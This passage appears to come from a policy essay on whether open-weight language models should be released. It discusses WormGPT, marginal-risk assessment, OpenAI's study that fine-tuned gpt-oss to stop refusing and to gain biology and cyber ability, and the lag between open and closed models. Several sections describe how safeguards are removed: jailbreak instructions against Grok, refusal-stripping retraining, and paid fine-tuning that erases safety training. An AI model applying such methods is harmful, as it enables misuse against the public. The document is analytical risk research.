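The evidence about WormGPT is weaker. In July 2023 the security company SlashNext described it as a paid service for criminals that could write convincing fraudulent emails, and reported that it was based on GPT-J. That information came from the seller, who had a reason to exaggerate. He closed the service within weeks, after it attracted a lot of publicity. SlashNext, which sells protection against such emails, did not show how much money anyone lost because of WormGPT.

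In 2025 another security company, Cato Networks, examined newer services sold under the same name. It found that one was built on Mixtral, an open model from Mistral, and another on xAI's Grok. The seller of the second was apparently paying for access to Grok and using instructions that got around its safeguards. Criminals therefore do not depend entirely on open weights, but Mistral cannot take back its weights the way xAI can close a customer's account.

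Both cases are evidence against the idea that misuse would come only from well-funded organisations. They don't prove EleutherAI's prediction wrong, because neither Kilcher nor the seller of WormGPT is known to have caused damage on the scale that EleutherAI had in mind.

### The marginal-risk test

The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which a large group of experts wrote for governments, records a broad consensus that openness should be judged by its marginal risk, the amount by which a release raises or lowers a risk compared with existing alternatives, such as closed models or other technology. For example, a fraudulent email written with GPT-J does not show how much harm the model's release caused, because the sender might have written a similar email without it.

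Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for estimating it and applied them to two kinds of misuse:

| Step | Finding flaws in software automatically | Making sexual images of people without their consent |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Attackers from lone hackers to states | Individuals and online groups |
| Find the risk without open models | Attackers already have automated tools | Editing software and older AI tools; users of one bot had made over 100,000 images |
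| Find the existing defences | Several layers of security; rewards for people who report flaws | Websites can remove images, but the software is widespread |
| Look for evidence of added risk | No known case of successful malicious use | Many real victims; non-experts can now target specific people |
| Ask how easily society can adapt | Defenders can use the same models | Very hard to stop the models; easier to limit the images' spread |
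| State the assumptions | Defenders keep better access to the best tools | People will go on misusing models already released |

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" concluded in February 2024 that the marginal risk of open models was low for finding software flaws and considerable for sexual images. The first conclusion is no longer reliable, because models have since become far better at finding flaws. The paper also reviewed seven earlier studies of misuse, six of which had left out or only partly covered some of the steps needed to assess marginal risk. Those six may still be right, but they could not establish how much risk open models had added. Several of its authors worked for EleutherAI, Meta or Hugging Face, which all publish open models.

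The test applies the rule for gains to people who want to do harm. If a criminal gains little from a release because similar models are already available, an honest user with the same needs gains little too. Anyone who defends the release therefore has to explain why honest users gain something that criminals do not.

Interpretability research is a good argument for open release, because researchers need the weights to look inside a model, while someone who sends fraudulent emails needs only the text it produces. But criminals also have a reason to prefer open weights, because nobody can watch what they do with a model on their own computer. A closed service is therefore a much worse alternative for a criminal who fears detection than for a student writing an essay.

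Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the test does not weigh harm against benefit and cannot cover risks nobody has thought of. The test can also make a series of releases look safer than it is. If each new open model is slightly more dangerous than the last, each release has a small marginal risk, but the tenth model may be far more dangerous than the first.

### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

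In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI researchers Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) applied this kind of comparison to gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the open models the company released in August 2025. They point out that the usual safety tests measure how often the released version refuses harmful requests, but anyone who has the weights can retrain it to stop refusing.

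They therefore took the role of an attacker with technical expertise and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, who could not train such a model from scratch but could do a lot of further training. They first used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods to train gpt-oss to comply with harmful requests. It then refused almost nothing and kept its general abilities. They also trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity.

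For biology, they compared the altered model with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. On OpenAI's four tests, it beat o3 by one point on one and scored lower on the other three. It was generally the strongest open model, but only by a little. In separate tests with the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 and roughly three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1 with web access. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

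The cybersecurity training made little difference. The altered model scored below o3 on every test, and none of the models could break into a simulated computer network without hints. Wallace and colleagues attributed most of the failures to general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal safety group reviewed this work and concluded that the altered model did not reach the "High" level of risk in either field. Wallace and colleagues thought the release might slightly extend what open models could do in biology but would add little risk. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

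The comparison probably overstates the risk of gpt-oss relative to the other open models, because the researchers did not give those models the same harmful training. But the researchers had limited training data and fairly simple tools, so a determined attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than they did. OpenAI was also testing its own product against its own threshold. The result applies to the models of mid-2025 and gives little reassurance about stronger ones. Wallace and colleagues expected that, if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open models might reach the High level.

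The attacker in the study has more money than most of the people an open release is meant to help. That makes the test stricter, but the danger is not limited to rich attackers because, as Tse and colleagues observe, one person can publish an altered version of a model for many others to download. People have already published altered versions of several open models, although most of these only remove refusals.

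The study also suggests that mild filtering of training data offers little protection. OpenAI had roughly halved some biological material in gpt-oss's training data, but the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose data had not been filtered this way. Much stricter filtering worked better. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues from EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute report that a model trained without texts on dangerous biology resisted long attempts to teach it the subject afterwards, though it could still use such information when supplied in the input. They could do this work because they could train their own models, which most less-funded researchers cannot do.

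### Does the benefit outweigh the harm?

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) keep marginal risk as the standard in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. They recognise that open models are valuable for research, but stress that users can remove safeguards more easily and that a developer cannot undo a release. The summary in IISD's *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions* adds that misuse of open models is harder to prevent and trace. Tse and colleagues read the 2026 report as saying that the benefits of openness may still outweigh the additional risk. Two years earlier, the NTIA, a US government agency, concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but that the government should prepare to act if the models became more capable.

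The best argument for releasing weights is that its benefits are already visible. Researchers have used open models to measure what language models memorise, find out how they store facts and show that their safeguards are weak. Other users have adapted open models to confidential data and neglected languages. Most of this would have been difficult or impossible with a closed model. Keeping weights private also protects the public less than it seems to, because criminals can get around the safeguards of paid services. One team removed a closed model's safety training through the developer's paid fine-tuning service.

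Much harm requires more than good text or information. The sender of a fraudulent email still has to get past spam filters, and someone with dangerous biological information still needs materials and laboratory skill. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from early 2024 in which access to a language model did not significantly improve people's ability to find information for a biological attack, compared with using the internet. But by July 2025 OpenAI was treating ChatGPT Agent, one of its closed products, as High risk in biology, so those results may not hold for newer models.

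The best argument against release is that one mistake could outweigh many benefits and nobody could correct it. A developer who discovers a dangerous ability in a closed model can restrict it the same day. After an open release, the developer can publish a safer version, but nobody has to use it. If a single user can cause a catastrophe, it doesn't help much that nearly all the others are honest. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement of research aims, accepts that open models spread power more widely and help safety research, but warns that some models might enable acute misuse if developers released their weights, even with safeguards.

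For this reason, *Beyond the binary*, a report from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, recommends opening a model only when there is credible evidence that its risks can be mitigated, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. This standard is hard to meet because researchers are still working out how to build safeguards that survive determined retraining, and a small group like EleutherAI could not have paid for a study like OpenAI's.

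For GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B, the case for release looks stronger. Researchers learned a good deal from them, and the known abuses were offensive or criminal but limited. Some misuse has surely gone unnoticed, because EleutherAI could not see what people did with its models, but these models were too weak to help much with the most serious crimes. This judgement does not apply to a model that could. A developer in doubt can first let selected researchers study the model and publish the weights later. The delay would mainly disadvantage people without the money or connections to be selected, whereas a harmful release could affect people who never used the model.

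## Does the argument hold when open models are close to the best closed ones?

EleutherAI was defending the release of GPT-NeoX-20B, a model well behind the best. Black and colleagues counted it as the 13th-largest dense language model, and it did not match GPT-3 even though it came out 21 months after the GPT-3 paper. The best open models of 2026 roughly match closed models only a few months old. The argument that leading laboratories gain little from an open release now depends on how many of them still have better models.

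### Who is ahead of the best open model?

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. Epoch AI requires results from at least four tests for each model, and sets the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. The table shows the scores Epoch AI published in May 2026 for leading models from eight developers. The last column applies the rule gain = max(0, R − B) to the weights of Kimi K2.6, the best open model in the table.

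| Developer | Model | Released | ECI | Range | Weights | Gain from Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 159.4 | 156–167 | Closed | None |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 156.6 | 154–165 | Closed | None |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 156.2 | 153–164 | Closed | None |
| Meta | Muse Spark | April 2026 | 155.1 | 151–164 | Closed | None |
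| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.6 | 148–159 | Open | (its own model) |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.6 Max Preview | April 2026 | 150.2 | 147–159 | Not stated | 1.4 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 149.9 | 148–157 | Not stated | 1.7 |
| xAI | Grok 4 | July 2025 | 147.4 | 144–154 | Closed | 4.2 |

Four developers were ahead of Kimi K2.6 and had no use for its weights. Together they had at least 14 models with higher scores, so Kimi K2.6 ranked 15th at best, slightly below GPT-NeoX-20B's rank by size in 2022. When a few companies each release several models a year, a rank like this is a poor measure of how far a model is behind the best ones.

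The gains for Alibaba and Z.ai are too small to mean much, given how wide the ranges are. Meta's lead over Kimi K2.6 is also smaller than the uncertainty in either score.

xAI is the clearest case of a well-funded laboratory that scored below an open model. Epoch AI estimates, speculatively, that Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, about 86 times as much as Kimi K2.5, an earlier open model that scored slightly higher. But Grok 4 was nine months older than Kimi K2.6, and xAI may have had something better by then. The comparison shows that a very large budget does not keep a model ahead for long, which is less than showing that xAI needed Moonshot's weights.

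The frontier has since moved a long way. Epoch AI's page on Claude Opus 4.6 gives 173 as the best ECI score in November 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked second when it was released in February and had fallen to 37th by November.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes a different index. In its September results, reproduced in the newsletter The Code, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with 53 points, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 had 48. None of the six highest scores listed belonged to an open model or to Google. Google then released Gemini 4 Carbon, which overtook GPT-6 Astra. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Carbon has 60 points on a newer version of the index, behind Claude Fable 5.2 with 65 and GPT-6.2 Astra with 62. These scores are not comparable with the September ones. So the group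 clearly ahead of the open models is small, and a rich company can drop out of it for a while.

### How many months behind are open models?

In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) found that the best open models were on average four months and 8 ECI points behind the best closed ones between January and May 2026. In October 2025, Epoch AI had found a lag of three months and about 7 points.

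A lag in months measures how long ago a closed model first reached the level that the best open model has now. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, gives a simple formula for one model:

lag = D − T

The lag is the time between the first date on which any closed model scored at least as high as the open model and the open model's release. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, the same as GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier. But Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60, so the lag doesn't measure how long an open developer would need to reach today's best model. Edwards and Emberson compared their 8-point gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and OpenAI took eight and a half months to get from one to the other.

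The estimated gap also depends on the choice of model and index. Applied to the ECI scores above, the formula puts Kimi K2.6 at least five months behind, because Google's Gemini 3 Pro had already scored 153.5 in November 2025. *Kimi K3*, a July 2026 article in the Interconnects newsletter, estimated that the gap had shrunk from a disputed six to nine months to three to five.

A four-month lag is still longer than most closed models stay in the lead. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year, and no model since has led for much more than three months. By the time an open model catches up with a leading closed model, another company's model has usually overtaken that one.

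### Larger gaps in particular skills

The lag is longer in some fields. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first comparison of open and closed models in cybersecurity. It found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for the open models AISI had tested through most of 2025.

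AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, covering skills such as finding software flaws and breaking encryption. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months before it. AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not the best closed model at the time of its release.

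AISI gave less weight to the network attacks because it had fewer of them than short tasks. It also thought it had slightly underestimated the open models, since it made no special effort to get the best out of them. The open models were also cheaper. A full attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or the newer Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

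Newer measurements fall at the upper end of AISI's range. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 finding that GLM-5.3, the best open model on its cybersecurity index, was six to seven months behind. A September test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly gave a lag of about seven months.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model in cybersecurity when it came out, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. CAISI and AISI then jointly tested Kimi K3. The Decoder reports that it did better than GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading American models.

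General test scores may make open models look closer to the best closed ones than they are. Epoch AI notes some evidence that developers of open models tune them more aggressively to do well on public tests. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi noted that a preliminary ECI estimate put that model exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models, and thought its practical performance fell short of its test scores. If the scores overstate what open models can do, the general lag is longer than four months, and leading laboratories have even less use for open weights than the scores suggest.

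### How distillation complicates the comparison

A company that keeps a model's weights private still passes on some of the model's abilities if others distil it. Meta made Muse Glimmer, a family of small open models, by distilling its own larger model, Muse Spark, according to *Meta embraces open-source AI models again* (Nolan, 2026). A developer can also distil a competitor's model, though this usually breaks the competitor's terms of service.

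If a developer builds an open model by distilling another company's model, that company gains very little from the weights because it already has the better model, but its other competitors may gain a lot. Suppose company A spends a billion dollars on a model, company B distils it and publishes the result, and company C downloads B's weights. C then has part of what A paid for without having been A's customer. EleutherAI's argument compares what each actor had before and after a release, so it includes C's gain but not A's loss of sales to C.

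The four-month lag might be the time a developer needs to copy abilities, through distillation, from models it can buy access to. Developing those abilities on its own would then take longer, and closed companies could lengthen the lag by releasing models later or restricting who may use them. If open developers mostly do their own work, these measures would have little effect.

Kimi K3's weaker results on a cybersecurity test may be a sign of distillation, as The Decoder suggests. AISI and CAISI used ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can get in exploiting 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, and Kimi K3 scored well below them. Distillation could explain the gap if closed services refuse many requests for attack code, because a model trained on their answers would have few examples to learn from.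 But Moonshot may have put less work into cybersecurity, and test scores aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

### What developers now release, and what they keep

Several of the largest companies now release an open model and keep a better one closed. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025 and GPT-5 two days later. Epoch AI scores them at 140.8 and 150.0 on the ECI. Artificial Analysis, quoted in Willison (2025), found that gpt-oss-120b was behind OpenAI's older o3 and o4-mini and open models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. Its advantage was that it could run on a single data-centre processor. This release fits EleutherAI's argument well, since the model met a need of people with modest hardware that no leading laboratory shared.

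Alibaba follows a similar policy. It published the weights of Qwen3-235B in July 2025, but Epoch AI lists the later and stronger Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through a paid service.

Moonshot AI, by contrast, offered its best model, Kimi K3, as a service from 16 July 2026 and promised to release the weights on 27 July, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* reports that the weights were published, along with code and some of the software Moonshot had used for training. The company has since told investors that it plans to sell shares in Hong Kong, according to a Bloomberg report that thezvi cites, so releasing the weights evidently did not ruin its business prospects.

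Meta's best models were open until April 2026, when it launched Muse Spark as a closed model. On 10 August it released Muse Glimmer, which can run on a laptop, and announced that it would also publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market.

Meta released the open-weight version on 15 October, according to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*. This version, Muse Spark Open, has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion for each token. Meta gave it extra safety training and said it had passed release criteria based on the company's own safety framework, according to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance*. By then Meta had the newer Muse Spark 1.3 and a stronger family, Muse Wonder, which it still offers only as a service, according to Arab 48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026).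 Meta had waited until it had better models of its own, much as EleutherAI released a model when other companies already had better ones.

### Zuckerberg's case for open models

Mark Zuckerberg published an essay on the day Meta released Muse Glimmer, arguing, according to Nolan's summary, that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI. He also wanted American open models to be the best in the world, because he did not think restricting access to foreign ones would work. He asked the US government to remove obstacles that American developers face and Chinese ones do not, including limits on training data.

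EleutherAI also wanted more than a few companies to be able to study and use language models, and Leahy also thought restrictions were futile. But the two arguments depend on nearly opposite facts. Black and colleagues thought their release would be fairly harmless because it would hardly affect the leading laboratories, whereas Zuckerberg wants open models to reduce the power of OpenAI and Anthropic. An open model can do that only if those companies' customers regard it as a serious alternative, so it has to be close to the frontier.

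Some evidence suggests that open models already have this effect. A commentator quoted by Axios said that American laboratories were "clearly worried", since their chief executives would otherwise have little reason to lobby Washington against open models. The executives could also be lobbying because they are concerned about security. Closed competitors also put pressure on one another. OpenAI cut the price of its best model by 20% in November 2026, after Google overtook it with a cheaper closed model.

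Zuckerberg's argument about China has a weakness that EleutherAI's argument did not have, because Chinese companies can download American weights as easily as anyone else. If Muse Spark Open were the best open model, Moonshot and Z.ai would be among those with the most to gain from it. So far they have little reason to use it. In Meta's own table, which Arab 48 repeats, Muse Spark Open scored 76.4 on a programming test where Kimi K3 scored 85, although it did better on a test of choosing and using software tools.

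Zuckerberg also has a commercial interest in the outcome. Nolan suggests that Meta may be trying to regain momentum after its recent models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. A company in that position loses less than the leaders would by giving a model away, and it gains more if customers stop paying for the leaders' models. Zuckerberg would probably find his point about concentration less attractive if Meta were in the lead, though that doesn't make it wrong. A year earlier, he had said he was worried that sharing very large models might mainly help competitors.

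### Which premises survive?

The claim that leading laboratories already have better models still holds for the few at the top, which gain little from an open model's weights, but it no longer holds for well-funded developers in general. In 2022, a company with the money to build a large model could expect to build a better one than GPT-NeoX-20B fairly easily. A company that wants to build a better model than Kimi K3 has to outdo one of the strongest developers in the world, so it may prefer to start from that developer's weights, as Cursor did with an earlier Kimi model.

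EleutherAI's point about feasibility holds up better. When an open model trails the best closed ones, a closed model has already shown that the open model's level of ability is possible.

An open model may still show that the same level of performance is possible with less compute. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, about an eleventh of its speculative figure of 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5. GPT-5 scored less than two points higher and came out almost six months earlier. A closed laboratory that saw such a figure would have reason to look for ways to train with less compute, even if it never ran the open model.

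The claim that models are interchangeable is harder to defend near the frontier. Few teams can build a model that is only a few months behind the best closed ones, and some of those teams may depend on distillation, so a release at this level saves its recipients much more work than GPT-NeoX-20B did. But users can choose among open models, since Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Meta all publish large ones. If one of these companies stopped, most users could switch to another company's model and lose a few months of progress.

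The conclusion that less-funded actors gain most is harder to defend, because the strongest open models have become so large. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly three times as many as Kimi K2.6. Even at half a byte each, these parameters take up 1,400 GB, which requires 18 data-centre processors with 80 GB of memory each. Muse Spark Open is easier to run, but Meta's suggested home set-up is still two top-end Mac Studio computers with up to 512 GB of memory each.

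People without such hardware can pay a hosting service, but the best open models are not especially cheap. Artificial Analysis (2026) put the average cost of a task at $0.94 with Kimi K3 and $1.04 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. GLM-5.2 cost $0.32 and DeepSeek V4 Pro $0.04, but both scored lower than Kimi K3. Someone with little money may therefore get more from a cheaper open model that is further behind the best closed ones.

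People with less funding may have to wait longer to benefit from open models. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from up to a year earlier. A company with its own servers can use an open model that is about four months behind the frontier, so it benefits sooner than a student with one graphics card.

The judgement that the benefits outweigh the harm has also lost some support. Leahy relied on GPT-3's use without catastrophe, which had lasted well over a year when GPT-NeoX-20B came out. With a lag of four months, a developer has only four months of experience with comparable closed models, whose owners can monitor users and withdraw access. AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare before attackers can get the same abilities without safeguards. That time is short, because Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3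 has already turned Firefox security fixes that were published but not yet distributed into working attacks for about $1,000 each.
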